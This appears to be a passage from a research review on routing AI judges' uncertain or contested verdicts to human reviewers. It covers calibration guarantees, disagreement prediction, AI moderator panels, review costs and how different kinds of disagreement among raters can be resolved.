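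Jung and colleagues tested the method on ChatArena, a set of real conversations in which people compared two chatbots' answers. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on about 78% of the pairs. With a target of 85% agreement, the three judges together gave verdicts on 63.2% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random divisions of the data. GPT-4 supplied only 17.5% of those verdicts. Using GPT-4 alone without calibration, and accepting its verdict whenever its confidence was at least 85%, met the target in 0.1% of the divisions.

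Most of the improvement from simulated annotators came from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating particular annotators. On another dataset, AlpacaEval, Jung and colleagues measured how well GPT-4's confidence distinguished its correct verdicts from its errors. The AUROC was 0.64 when they read the confidence from a single prompt and 0.72 with simulated annotators. It was still 0.71 when they replaced the annotators' choices with random ones.

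### What the guarantee means when people split

The guarantee covers only the average agreement on accepted verdicts, not any single verdict or the items the judges decline. It can fail up to 10% of the time because of an unlucky calibration set, and it assumes new items resemble the calibration items. Jung and colleagues tested this assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others. The method still met its targets more than 90% of the time.

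"Human agreement" here means agreement with a single label, which is the majority's choice when an item has several ratings. A judge gets full credit for matching that choice, however narrow the majority. In one accepted example, the judge compared two summaries of a post by an 18-year-old who wanted a first credit card. Its verdict counted as agreeing with people, although only 60% of the raters shared its preference.

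ChatArena has only one person's label per pair, which makes the guarantee stricter. On a pair that splits raters 60–40, even the best verdict matches a randomly chosen rater only 60% of the time. If the labelers are typical raters, the judges can reach 85% agreement only when the majority's share of raters averages at least 85% across the pairs they accept. A developer who wants confidence routing to screen out contested cases should therefore calibrate on individual raters' labels instead of majority labels.

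Jung and colleagues collected three to five new ratings on each of 600 ChatArena pairs to see whether the judges declined the pairs that people disagreed about. On average, 90.2% of raters chose the more popular answer on pairs the judges had accepted, compared with 81.5% on pairs they had declined. This difference is statistically significant but only about half the standard deviation within each group. Raters agreed on many of the declined pairs and disagreed on some of the accepted ones.

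### Accepting more verdicts

In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) try to accept more verdicts with less computation. The judge compares each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, because judges often favor an answer for its position. The method then averages the judge's two probabilities that a given answer is better and uses the entropy of that average to measure uncertainty. If a judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, the average is 60%. The entropy is then 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1, although the judge looked confident in the first comparison.

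SCOPE also sets its threshold more leniently than Jung and colleagues do. For a target of 10%, each accepted error in the calibration set adds 0.9 to a total, and each accepted correct verdict subtracts 0.1. A threshold passes if the total is −1 or lower. With 100 accepted verdicts, SCOPE allows nine errors (8.1 − 9.1 = −1), whereas Jung and colleagues' method would allow only five. The difference arises because SCOPE is designed to keep the error rate below 10% on average over many calibration sets. Jung and colleagues' method is designed to keep it below 10% for at least nine calibration sets in ten, which is more useful to a company that calibrates once.

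The published theorem is also too broad. It is stated for every judge, but it fails for one that is wrong 15% of the time regardless of its confidence. About one time in five, that judge's ten most confident verdicts in the calibration set will all be correct by luck, and a threshold will pass. But 15% of the new verdicts accepted under that threshold will still be wrong, since no threshold can lower this judge's error rate. The proof doesn't account for the developer having chosen the threshold by looking at the calibration items and not the new one. Jung and colleagues' method would accept a threshold for such a judge at most 10% of the time.

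In Badshah and colleagues' experiments, the judges' uncertainty helped predict their errors, and the average error rate stayed just below 10% on the three main benchmarks. The table shows how many verdicts SCOPE could accept with a 10% error target. The ranges cover four judges on the first three benchmarks and two smaller judges on the others.

| Benchmark | Error rate with no items declined | Share of verdicts accepted |
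|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, mixed preferences | 12–24% | 59–98% |
| Chatbot Arena, user preferences | 20–25% | 43–58% |
| MT-Bench, multi-turn conversations | 22–27% | 25–54% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, safety preferences | 33% | 14–20% |
| JudgeBench, difficult reasoning | 40% | 2–11% |

These judges are much weaker than the best current models, which would probably accept more items. Still, a company with a small review budget may be unable to use such a guarantee. If people can review only 5% of items, they cannot review the half or more that a judge declines on MT-Bench. The company would have to rank items by the judge's confidence and accept whatever error rate results.

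SCOPE accepted more verdicts on MT-Bench than Trust or Escalate, which accepted 17% to 23%, but the comparison was uneven. When Badshah and colleagues tested Trust or Escalate for the SCOPE paper, they measured confidence by counting the votes of five simulated annotators, so it could take only three values. Jung and colleagues' original method averaged the annotators' probabilities, which ranks verdicts more finely.

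The judge's stated confidence was useless for ranking its errors, as in Lail's tests. Its AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.50 on the three main benchmarks, compared with 0.69 to 0.82 for SCOPE's measure.

The results depend heavily on the calibration data. When Badshah and colleagues calibrated on RewardBench, the easiest benchmark, and tested on MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena, 15% to 20% of accepted verdicts were wrong instead of 10%. Mistakes in the calibration labels made the method too cautious. Reversing 10% of the labels cut the share of verdicts accepted from one judge on MT-Bench from 51% to 14%. The method counts any disagreement with a label as the judge's error, even if the label is careless or reflects a minority opinion, so inconsistent raters could cause it to send nearly everything to people.

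Confidence is also less informative when a judge has to choose the best of many answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, checked how often a higher confidence threshold led to lower agreement with people. For one large judge choosing between summaries, this happened in 14% of comparisons with five candidates and 34% with twenty, compared with 50% by chance. Having the judge make a shortlist first and then choose from it reduced this to 4% or less. However, the paper's guarantee assumes that people have a single favorite answer to every question, so it excludes contested cases.

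An AI judge can also put uncertain items through a second kind of evaluation before it declines to give a verdict. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), this increased the share of verdicts accepted, and the error rate stayed at or below the target in every configuration tested.

### Do people do better on the items that the AI declines?

These guarantees cover only the AI's errors. The deferral rule also requires reviewers to do better than the AI on the items they receive. Jain and colleagues measured whether they do in their fact-checking study. They took 1,918 factual sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, and trained fact-checkers established which were accurate. The AI judge divided each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. Separately, 475 crowd workers checked the sentences online without AI help,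 and about five or six people checked each one.

| Who gave the verdict | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 least confident |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority of unassisted people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with unassisted people taking the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people who saw its evidence taking the 280 | 91.3% | 84.5% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. They got about 30 more of these right than the AI did, so using their answers for these sentences raised overall accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. (The paper's appendix gives the human majority's overall accuracy as 84.7%, not 80.6%, but that is still below the AI's.) The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences, so the gain is probably slightly overstated, but routing also beat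 the AI alone at a range of other thresholds.

Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways for the AI to help the reviewers. Only showing them the AI's search results and quoted evidence, without its reasoning or verdict, significantly improved their accuracy on the 280 sentences. Individual reviewers were right 73.3% of the time with this help and 67.3% without it. The evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was correct, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong.

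Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict as well made people rely on it too much. Their accuracy rose to about 85% when the AI was right but fell significantly when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Another group saw the AI argue for both "accurate" and "inaccurate", as in a one-round debate. Their accuracy was 64.9%, not significantly different from that of people without help. This was a weak test of debate, because the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides and the raters had a lot of text to read. All nine kinds of help also made people slower.

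The 91.3% in the table comes from another experiment with more ratings per sentence, in which 264 people saw the evidence. Some had taken part in the earlier experiments, so practice may explain part of the improvement. In a later round, unassisted individuals were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%, and seeing the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Combined accuracy was 90.3% with unassisted people and 90.5% with people who saw the evidence. Showing experienced raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, reduced their individual accuracy to 70.0%. A company would therefore need to keep testing both its threshold and the help it gives reviewers.

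Without an answer key that is independent of the reviewers, like the one in fact-checking, it is easy to underestimate how well people do on contested items. He and colleagues explain that selecting items because raters disagreed, and then comparing each rater with the others, makes the raters look unreliable. An AI judge looks better partly because its scores played no part in the selection. The researchers checked this by putting a human rater in the AI's place and selecting code summaries on which the remaining raters disagreed. That person showed the same apparent advantage that GPT-4-turbo had shown in judging whether a summary covered the code's content. A router trained on such comparisons could wrongly treat human review as least useful on the items where people disagree most.

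### What does it cost to catch an error?

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the company Zefr, examine the cost of review in content moderation. They trained a small model to predict when a larger moderation model was wrong, and sent the items with the highest predicted risk of error to people. The predictor used the moderation model's answer probabilities, its stated confidence, and whether it had labeled the evidence or the rule inconclusive. Bachar and colleagues suggest sending items with inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers and using items with inconclusive rules to improve the moderation policy.

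On text, the predictor identified errors better than any single measure of confidence for all seven moderation models tested. The AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.93 for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 0.90 to 0.91 for GPT-4o. On videos in 12 languages, the predictor beat the best single measure for three of nine models and did worse for the other six, usually by very little.

The paper reports large savings. For GPT-4o-mini on text, the expected cost was $38 with the predictor, compared with $132 with the best single measure, the gap in probability between the two most likely answers. However, the cost formula counts the saving from each caught error twice, by removing the error from the missed errors and then subtracting the cost of a mistake again, so these figures are not ordinary totals.

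Based on the published accuracy scores, GPT-4o-mini was wrong on 150 of the about 900 items in the test set.

| How the router chose items | Items reviewed | Errors caught | Reviews per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | 148 | 105 | 1.4 |
| Gap between the top two answers | 331 | 117 | 2.8 |

The predictor halved the number of reviews needed to catch an error. But Bachar and colleagues assume that a mistake costs only about 1.6 times as much as a review. At that ratio, and with reviewers who are always right, the predictor saves money with only two of the seven models, and barely does so with one of them, GPT-4o-mini. With the other five, the reviews cost more than the mistakes they prevent. If a mistake cost ten times as much as a review, the predictor would save money with all seven.

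## Does predicted disagreement pick out the cases that people contest?

Some routers use an AI judge's confidence to find its likely mistakes, but several groups have built routers that predict disagreement among people instead. Gurari and Grauman (2016), in *Visual Question*, built an early one for questions about pictures. Ten people asked what food was on a plate all said pizza, while ten asked why a woman's head was blurry gave ten different answers, including "photoshop" and "ghost". Gurari and Grauman trained a model to predict which questions a crowd would agree on, then collected fewer answers to those and more to the rest. This typically saved at least 20% of the human work without losing any of the information the crowd supplied.

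Their goal was to collect every plausible answer, so it was by definition useful to collect more answers to a question that divided people. Oversight routing is harder because it has to find contested items within a small review budget, and reviewing those items has to lead to better decisions.

### One network that predicts toxicity and disagreement

Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, trained one small network to predict both whether most raters would call an online comment toxic and how much they would disagree. They trained it on 315,685 comments with at least ten ratings each. The disagreement score is 1 − 2|a − 0.5|, where a is the share of raters who called the comment toxic. It is 0 if raters are unanimous, 0.6 if they split 70–30 and 1 if they split evenly.

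Each prediction comes with an interval from conformal prediction, a method that uses a model's past errors to set a margin of error. The developer keeps some labelled comments out of training as a calibration set and chooses how often the interval should contain the true value. Villate-Castillo and colleagues chose 90%. Suppose the calibration set has 99 comments. The model predicts the disagreement on each one, and the developer sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. If that error is 0.3, every new prediction gets a margin of 0.3 on each side, so a prediction of 0.5 becomes an interval from 0.2 to 0.8.

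This works because the error for a new comment from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to the other 99. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of those 99 errors.

For a yes-or-no label, the interval becomes a set of labels. The error is one minus the probability the model gave the correct label. If the 90th error is 0.6, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.4. A comment with an 80% chance of being toxic gets only the label "toxic", while a comment with a 55% chance gets both labels.

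Like Jung and colleagues' guarantee, this one holds only on average, so the intervals could contain the true value much less often for some kinds of comment, such as sarcastic ones.

This system sends a comment to a moderator if the comment's set contains both labels or if the top of its disagreement interval reaches a level the moderators have chosen. If they choose a lower level, they receive more comments.

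The disagreement intervals were too wide to be very informative about any one comment. With the simplest method, they were about 0.64 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. The narrowest intervals were 0.52 wide, but only 79% of them contained the true value. The simplest method also gives every comment the same margin. If that margin is 0.3, the top of the interval reaches 0.8 exactly when the forecast reaches 0.5. The conformal step therefore moves the threshold but does not change which comments rank highest.

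Villate-Castillo and colleagues evaluated the reviews with three measures:

- **Model Uncertainty-aware Review Efficiency (MURE)** is the share of comments with both labels in their set on which the network's toxicity verdict was wrong.
- **Comment Ambiguity-aware Review Efficiency (CARE)** is the share of truly ambiguous comments that the disagreement forecast sends to review. A comment is truly ambiguous if its real disagreement score reaches the moderators' level.
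- **Review F1** combines the two as 2 × MURE × CARE / (MURE + CARE).

The table compares the joint network with two separate networks, one for each prediction. It uses the version trained on squared error with the simplest intervals.

| Measure | Joint network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score for toxicity | 72.5 | 71.6 |
| Average error in the disagreement forecast | 0.169 | 0.169 |
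| MURE | 0.411 | 0.408 |
| Review F1 | 0.553 | 0.551 |
| Unambiguous comments sent to review | 56.2% | 56.4% |
| Correlation between being sent to review as ambiguous and real disagreement | 0.462 | 0.457 |

The joint network did slightly better on most measures, but the differences are small enough that another training run might reverse some of them. Its clearest advantage is that it needs only one network.

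Review F1 is also a poor guide to how well the router finds contested comments. The researchers set the threshold so that CARE was 85% for both systems. The two systems' Review F1 scores can therefore differ only because of MURE, which concerns the network's mistakes rather than disagreement.

The percentage of unambiguous comments sent to review is more useful. The router had to send moderators 56% of the unambiguous comments to find 85% of the ambiguous ones. If a quarter of comments were ambiguous, moderators would have to review about 63% of all comments.

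One version of the joint network showed an apparent large improvement that is hard to trust. It found 95% of the ambiguous comments while sending only 43% of the others to review, compared with 79% for separate networks. But its choices were less correlated with real disagreement than the separate networks' choices (0.20 against 0.34), and its intervals contained the true value only 79% of the time.

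The disagreement forecast found ambiguous comments that the toxicity classifier's own uncertainty missed. That uncertainty alone could identify at most about 45% of the ambiguous comments. However, Villate-Castillo and colleagues tested the system only on comments with at least ten ratings. Of these, 39% were toxic, compared with 8% in the full collection. They acknowledge that they have not shown how the system would perform on ordinary traffic.

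### Five moderators played by one model

Wawer and Chudziak looked for contested posts without training on human ratings. They used GPT-5.4-Nano for five AI moderators, each with a different focus: preventing harm, context, community norms, free expression, or the law. Each moderator interpreted the post, listed the relevant considerations and trade-offs, and voted to keep or remove it.

The researchers then measured how similar the five explanations were using a text-embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers. They counted the explanations as similar if their average similarity was at least 0.72, a threshold chosen using 200 separate posts. They counted the moderators as agreeing if at least four of the five voted the same way, so a split always means a 3–2 vote.

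These two distinctions give four states. The table shows how the 1,000 test posts, from the Measuring Hate Speech collection, were distributed among them. Human disagreement is the standard deviation of the raters' scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The last column comes from *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers.

| Explanations | Votes | Posts | Average human disagreement | Proposed action |
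|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Agree | 41 | 0.59 | Accept the verdict |
| Different | Agree | 197 | 0.34 | Accept the verdict and keep the different explanations |
| Different | Split | 635 | 0.73 | Get more context or deliberate again |
| Similar | Split | 127 | 0.81 | Send to people |

The idea behind the last row is that moderators who describe a post the same way but vote differently are probably weighing values differently. If they also describe it differently, the post may just be unclear.

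Wawer and Chudziak defined contested posts as the quarter with the most human disagreement. The four-state method ranked these above other posts with an AUROC of 0.72. Vote entropy, which ignores the explanations, scored 0.66, and a single moderator's stated confidence scored 0.61. Ranking posts only by how much the explanations differed scored 0.68. A classifier trained on 200 posts with human ratings scored 0.73, slightly above the four-state method, but it used the AI moderators' votes and explanations, so it needed as much computation to run.

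The lead over stated confidence is clear, but the other gaps are less certain. With 250 contested posts and 750 others, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02. The researchers also did not repeat the model runs to see how much the results vary.

The advantage depended on giving the moderators different roles. When all five had the same prompt, the four-state method's F1 score fell from 0.59 to 0.50, slightly below the score from differences in explanation alone. Seven roles did about as well as five, and three did somewhat worse. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and MiniMax M3 gave similar results to GPT-5.4-Nano, with F1 scores of 0.57 and 0.58.

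#### Too many splits to review

The AI moderators split on 762 of the 1,000 posts, about three times the number of contested posts. Vote entropy can't rank these 762 posts, because every 3–2 vote has the same entropy. A router that could send only 200 posts to review would have to pick them at random from the 762. Even if all 250 contested posts were among the 762, the router would find only about 66 of them, or 26%.

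The AI moderators' votes are more useful for identifying posts that don't need extra human review than for choosing which ones do. Human disagreement averaged 0.38 when the AI moderators agreed and 0.74 when they split. Vote entropy's AUROC of 0.66 is almost exactly what it would be if every contested post were among the 762 on which the AI moderators split. In that case, a company could skip the other 238 posts at little risk, but it would still need another way to choose among the 762.

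The explanations help only a little with that choice. A router limited to 200 reviews would send people all 127 posts in the last row of the table and then have to choose 73 of the 635 posts in the row above. Wawer and Chudziak do not explain how their method ranks posts within a state. The method must rank them somehow, because sending all 762 posts to review would give an F1 score of at most 0.49, below the 0.59 they report.

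The earlier paper had the same difficulty. On 600 posts, its rule found 84.5% of the contested ones, but only 40.1% of the posts it selected were contested. These figures imply that it selected about 70% of all posts, and a random selection of that size would have found about 70% of the contested ones. *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*, a preliminary workshop paper on the same method, had already found that differences in the explanations alone predicted human conflict only weakly.

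#### What the four states mean

The results only partly fit the theory behind the four states. Under the theory, posts on which the moderators agreed for similar reasons should be the easiest to automate, but people disagreed about them much more than about posts on which the moderators agreed for different reasons (0.59 against 0.34). The first group had only 41 posts, but the earlier paper found the same pattern. A company that followed the proposed rules would accept the AI's verdict on posts in the first group without review.

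The explanations may also not be the real reasons for the votes, since a model can write a plausible justification for any decision. Wawer and Chudziak describe a post complaining that "these people" had lost touch with reality and were destroying what "we" had built. The harm and community moderators voted to remove it, and the free-expression and legal moderators voted to keep it. Human disagreement was 0.82. This looks like a conflict of values, but raters would also disagree if they imagined different targets, since the post doesn't say who "these people" are.

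All five moderators use the same model, so they may share its blind spots. Using different models might help, since the 13 models in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* disagreed most on texts that also divided people. No study has compared single-model and mixed-model panels on the same posts. Wawer and Chudziak also tested only English posts from one public collection, which the models may have seen in training, and no human reviewers took part.

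### What an AUROC of 0.72 means for reviewers

To see what an AUROC of 0.72 means for reviewers, suppose a company has 10,000 items, of which 2,500 are contested, and people can review 2,000. Assume the router's scores for contested and uncontested items follow normal distributions with equal variance. The average contested item then scores √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.72) = 0.82 standard deviations higher than the average uncontested one, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. The 2,000 highest-scoring items include 39% of the contested items and 14% of the others.

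| Signal | AUROC | Contested items found | Reviews of uncontested items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.50 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 720 | 1,280 |
| Four states | 0.72 | 980 | 1,020 |
| Classifier trained on 200 rated posts | 0.73 | 1,010 | 990 |
| Perfect ranking | 1.00 | 2,000 | 0 |

The four-state method would find almost twice as many contested items as random selection. It would still miss 61% of them, and about half of the reviews would go to items that people mostly agree on. Real scores may not follow normal distributions, so these numbers are only rough estimates.

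The router's results also depend on the share of items that are contested. In *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026), disputed cases made up about one in seven of 4.3 million moderation actions on 24 Reddit forums. If one item in seven were contested in the example above, the same router would find about 620 of 1,430 contested items, and 69% of the reviews would go to uncontested items.

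The Reddit figure only indirectly measures how often people would disagree. Almost half of the actions in disputed cases came from cases that involved a bot, and people were often just reversing decisions made by its crude word filter. One bot removed a comment because "entrenched" contains "tren", a string in its filter for transgender topics. But most posts never get a second look, so many disagreements between moderators don't appear in the logs.

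### Do reviews of contested cases lead to better decisions?

AI verdicts may need the most help on contested cases. Alipour and colleagues asked six language models to decide whether Reddit comments should stay up, given the forum's rules. The best model, Llama 70B, had an F1 score of 0.61 on comments that human moderators had handled without dispute and 0.51 on comments they had disputed among themselves.

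But extra reviewers may not do much better on those cases. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence. It describes a tool that recommends some Reddit comments for a vote by several moderators. The tool uses a model to predict how each moderator would vote, then estimates from those predictions how likely two moderators are to disagree.

The researchers simulated the tool on the toxicity ratings that Gordon and colleagues had used, with five raters per comment. One randomly chosen rater made the initial decision. If the router selected the comment, a second rater voted, and a third broke any tie. The researchers then checked how often the final decision matched the majority of all five raters, using these rules to select comments:

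- at random
- by predicted disagreement
- by how far the initial decision was from the predicted average vote
- by a combination of the last two

Selecting comments by predicted disagreement revealed more split votes than random selection did, but it did not seem to make decisions more consistent with the majority. Selecting comments where the first rater had probably gone against the majority revealed the most split votes. It also made decisions almost as consistent as giving every comment a panel did, while sending just over 30% of comments to one.

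A short calculation shows why. If five raters split 3–2, a single rater matches the majority 60% of the time and a panel of three drawn from the five matches it 70% of the time. If they split 4–1, a single rater matches it 80% of the time and a panel always does, because the one dissenter is outvoted. The panel therefore improves agreement with the majority twice as much on the less contested comment. If a rule sends comments to the panel when the first rater was probably the lone dissenter, the panel will correct the decision whenever that prediction is right.

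This counts against the original argument for predicting disagreement. Raghu and colleagues assumed that the patients who would benefit from a second opinion were those whose doctors would disagree. In the simulation, a second opinion was most valuable when the first one was unusual. An AI oversight system could apply the same idea by comparing the AI judge's verdict with a forecast of the majority verdict, though Koshy and colleagues tested it only on first decisions made by humans.

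The researchers repeated the simulation with a more realistic task, in which 34 crowd workers applied a real forum rule against rudeness. Each training comment had only one label, as in most moderation logs. The disagreement forecasts were weaker, with an AUROC of 0.63 compared with 0.69 for the toxicity ratings, and the best rule had to send about 60% of comments to a panel. When predicting whether six other raters would largely agree, the model and the crowd workers were each right about 62% of the time. Judging by the other scores they report, always predicting agreement would have been right about 61% of the time.

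Six volunteer moderators also tried the tool. Five of them considered calling a panel when the model's prediction differed from their own decision, but only two said they would call one because it predicted a split.

#### When disagreement and cost point to different cases

Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, found a similar gap between detecting disagreement and improving decisions. He tested a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities on 142,658 comments, at a cost of $0.000025 per comment. The model's confidence about whether a comment was toxic did not help identify the quarter of comments with the most disagreement (AUROC 0.46). Averaging the entropy of its answers to six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was obscene, threatening or insulting, raised the AUROC to 0.75.

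This signal was not reliable across datasets. On comments from Measuring Hate Speech, the collection that Wawer and Chudziak used, its AUROC was only 0.52. Yadav attributes this to the six questions, which match the reasons people disagree about toxicity but not the reasons they disagree about hate speech.

The signal did not reduce the cost of moderation, even on the first dataset, where it found contested comments well. Yadav set the cost of leaving up a toxic comment at 5, of removing a harmless one at 1 and of a human review at 0.5, and treated the share of raters who call a comment toxic as the probability that it is toxic. If raters split evenly, removing the comment costs 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 on average. A review costs the same, so it saves nothing. At these costs, a review saves the most when five out of six raters find the comment harmless. Leaving the comment up then costs 5 × 1/6 = 0.83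 on average and removing it costs 1 × 5/6 = 0.83, so a review saves 0.33.

Averaged over different review budgets, the penalty was 0.542 when the router chose comments by the six-question disagreement signal and 0.546 when it chose at random. It was 0.504 when the router chose by the model's confidence, and would have been 0.417 with perfect knowledge of the raters' votes. Confidence did best in 12 of the 15 combinations of penalties that Yadav tried. The disagreement signal did best only when the penalties for the two kinds of mistake were fairly similar.

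Confidence worked well partly by luck. The model overestimated toxicity, so when it gave a comment a 50% probability of being toxic, only about 24% of raters on average agreed. That happened to be close to one in six (about 17%), the share at which reviews save the most. Yadav recommends correcting the probabilities and then ranking comments by the expected cost of the automatic decision.

Like the deferral rule, his calculation counts only wrong labels, not the harm of overruling a large minority without considering its reasons. It also assumes that a review settles the matter.

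#### What a decisive trial would measure

None of these studies measured whether decisions improved when people reviewed the items each router selected. A decisive trial would compare decision quality for the same number of reviewer hours, rather than the same number of items, because contested items may take longer to decide. It could randomly assign similar items to routers that use predicted disagreement, the AI judge's confidence, expected cost or chance. People would also need to review a random sample of the items each router did not select, to see what it missed.

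For factual questions, the trial can measure decision quality against an independent answer key, as in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study. For contested questions, agreement with the majority is a poor measure because it counts as fully correct a decision that two of five raters reject. The trial could instead measure how often decisions are overturned on appeal, or how often a second, independent panel reaches the same decision. Wawer and Chudziak propose a similar study, which would compare the decision quality, consistency, workload and review time of their method with those of routing by confidence and routing by votes.

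## Where should a contested case be sent?

A review can improve a decision only if the reviewer supplies something the case lacks, and a predicted split among raters doesn't show what that is. Two posts with the same 55–45 forecast may need different treatment, because one depends on a fact that somebody could look up and the other on which of two values should take priority.

### An example of each cause

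Raters sometimes disagree because they lack facts. Suppose they disagree about whether a chatbot is right that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical masks do. (The claim is an example from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025).) Published measurements are relevant here, so the router should send the claim to someone who will search for them, to an expert, or to a debate in which two AI systems argue before a judge. If the missing fact is about the item itself, such as whom a post means by "these people", raters need to see the rest of the thread.

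Other disagreements come from unclear instructions. Suppose a comment calls a tax plan idiotic, and the instructions don't cover whether contempt for a policy counts as toxic. Whoever writes the instructions should decide. In an experiment in *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023), crowd workers who had discussed disputed comments proposed the rule "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." Unlike a vote on the tax comment, a rule like this also settles every later comment of the same kind.

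When raters disagree because their values conflict, where the case should go depends on what the system has to produce. Suppose a post mocks a religious figure. Raters all understand the joke, but some put free expression first and others put protecting believers from contempt first. More evidence wouldn't settle their disagreement, yet the platform has to either keep the post or remove it. It needs to send the case to a representative panel, or to an official who has the authority to decide and must answer for the decision.

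A chatbot can often present both sides of a contested case instead of choosing one. If a user asks whether to break a promise to a friend to obey the law, the chatbot can set out the case for each choice and explain what might favour one over the other, such as how serious the offence is. The developer then doesn't have to decide which choice is right, and the reviewers check that the answer presents both views fairly.

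Raters disagree about many cases for more than one reason. Chen and Zhang supply missing context before anyone deliberates, because people who imagine different versions of a post can't usefully argue about it.

### Estimating a split is different from settling it

Lail recommends using expert labels where the AI judge lacks knowledge, not where experts genuinely disagree. This seems to conflict with the advice of Wawer and Chudziak, who want people to decide the posts that show signs of conflicting values.

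The advice conflicts only if a label and a decision are the same thing. Suppose 100 people have rated the religious joke and split 50–50. By Lail's formula, if the judge's forecast is worth five labels, a first rating of a new post with the same forecast would reduce the variance of the estimated share about 300 times as much as one more rating of the joke, so paying for that extra rating would be a waste of money. But the platform still has to decide whether to keep or remove the joke, and knowing very precisely that raters are evenly split doesn't help it decide.

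An official who rules on the joke decides which values take priority, rather than adding a 101st vote. Wawer and Chudziak write that uncertainty of this kind can be resolved "only by specifying which values to prioritize". They are concerned with who has the authority to settle the split, while Lail is concerned with estimating it.

A router can follow both pieces of advice if it distinguishes the judge's uncertainty about its prediction from lasting disagreement among raters. When the judge is very uncertain, the router should collect a few ratings, because the predicted dispute may not exist. When the judge is fairly certain and the predicted disagreement is still large, the router should stop collecting ratings and send the case for a review of why people disagree. Only a conflict of values needs a ruling about values, and Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that their method cannot identify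 the cause of a disagreement.

### Does matching the remedy to the cause help?

Chen and Zhang tested this by having raters score 50 pairs of words for similarity and 50 Wikipedia comments for toxicity. Each rater marked a range of acceptable scores instead of a single one. If everyone marks a wide range, the item is ambiguous. If some raters mark a narrow range near the bottom and others a narrow range near the top, each rater is sure but they disagree with each other.

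The researchers tried two remedies. To reduce ambiguity, they showed raters an example sentence for each word or, for each comment, the comment it replied to. To reduce disagreement, they had small groups discuss the items and write guidelines, then added those guidelines to the instructions. New raters then scored all the items under each condition.

Each remedy reduced the problem it was meant for. Context reduced ambiguity in the most ambiguous tenth of items by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. The guidelines reduced disagreement in the most disputed tenth by 22.2% and 11.2%, respectively. Swapping the remedies produced no significant reduction. Each tenth contained only five of the 50 items, and items chosen for extreme scores tend to get less extreme scores when new people rate them. But that tendency would have made the swapped remedies look more effective too, so it can't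 explain the whole pattern.

Applying one remedy to every item worked less well. The guidelines had no significant effect across all 50 word pairs or all 50 comments. Context reduced average ambiguity but increased average disagreement by 2.1% for word pairs and 3.5% for comments, although neither increase was significant. Chen and Zhang then simulated giving context to the most ambiguous tenth of items, guidelines to the most disputed tenth, and nothing to the rest. Average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but not significantly.

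This is encouraging but limited evidence for matching. It also came from measured ambiguity and disagreement. A router that acts before anyone has rated an item would have to predict both the disagreement and its cause, which is harder.

Missing context may be the best cause of disagreement to look for first. In the study by Borgohain and Mariathas, doctors disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the health question was ambiguous or lacked context, about twice the rate for other cases. Asking the user a follow-up question could remove some of those disagreements without taking any of the doctors' time.

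### More raters, or raters who talk

Adding raters helps most when a question has a right answer and people make different mistakes. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, a majority vote of unassisted people was right 5.5 percentage points more often than the average individual. But extra votes can't correct a mistake that most raters share, and in a genuine dispute they mostly confirm that people disagree. *Predicting worker disagreement for more effective crowd labeling* reports that removing disputed tweets from the training data improved a sentiment model, while buying more labels for them did not.

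Discussion can do more than a vote because one rater may have noticed something the others missed. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues recruited 316 crowd workers to study when discussion works. Some judged whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic, using reviews on which five earlier raters had split 3–2. Others judged whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place, a task with official guidelines.

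Workers first labelled the items alone. The researchers then formed groups of three with one dissenter each, and the groups discussed their cases in two rounds of text chat. Afterwards each person privately chose a label or marked the case "irresolvable". Some people dropped out, leaving 308 groups of two or three.

On the 25 sentences with known answers, workers labelled more accurately after discussion. Neither the workers who only looked again nor those who saw how their group had voted, without discussing it, improved significantly. The improvement therefore seems to have come from the arguments, though these comparison groups had only 24 and 26 people.

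Whether a group reached agreement depended on why its members thought they had disagreed. If all of them called the case subjective, the odds of agreement were about a ninth as high as when none did. If all of them blamed vague definitions or contradictory evidence, the odds were a little under a quarter as high as when none did. Groups that blamed missing context were more likely to settle on the correct answer, and groups that felt they lacked expertise were more likely to settle on a wrong one. This last result is a good reason to send such cases to an expert instead of letting non-experts talk until they agree.

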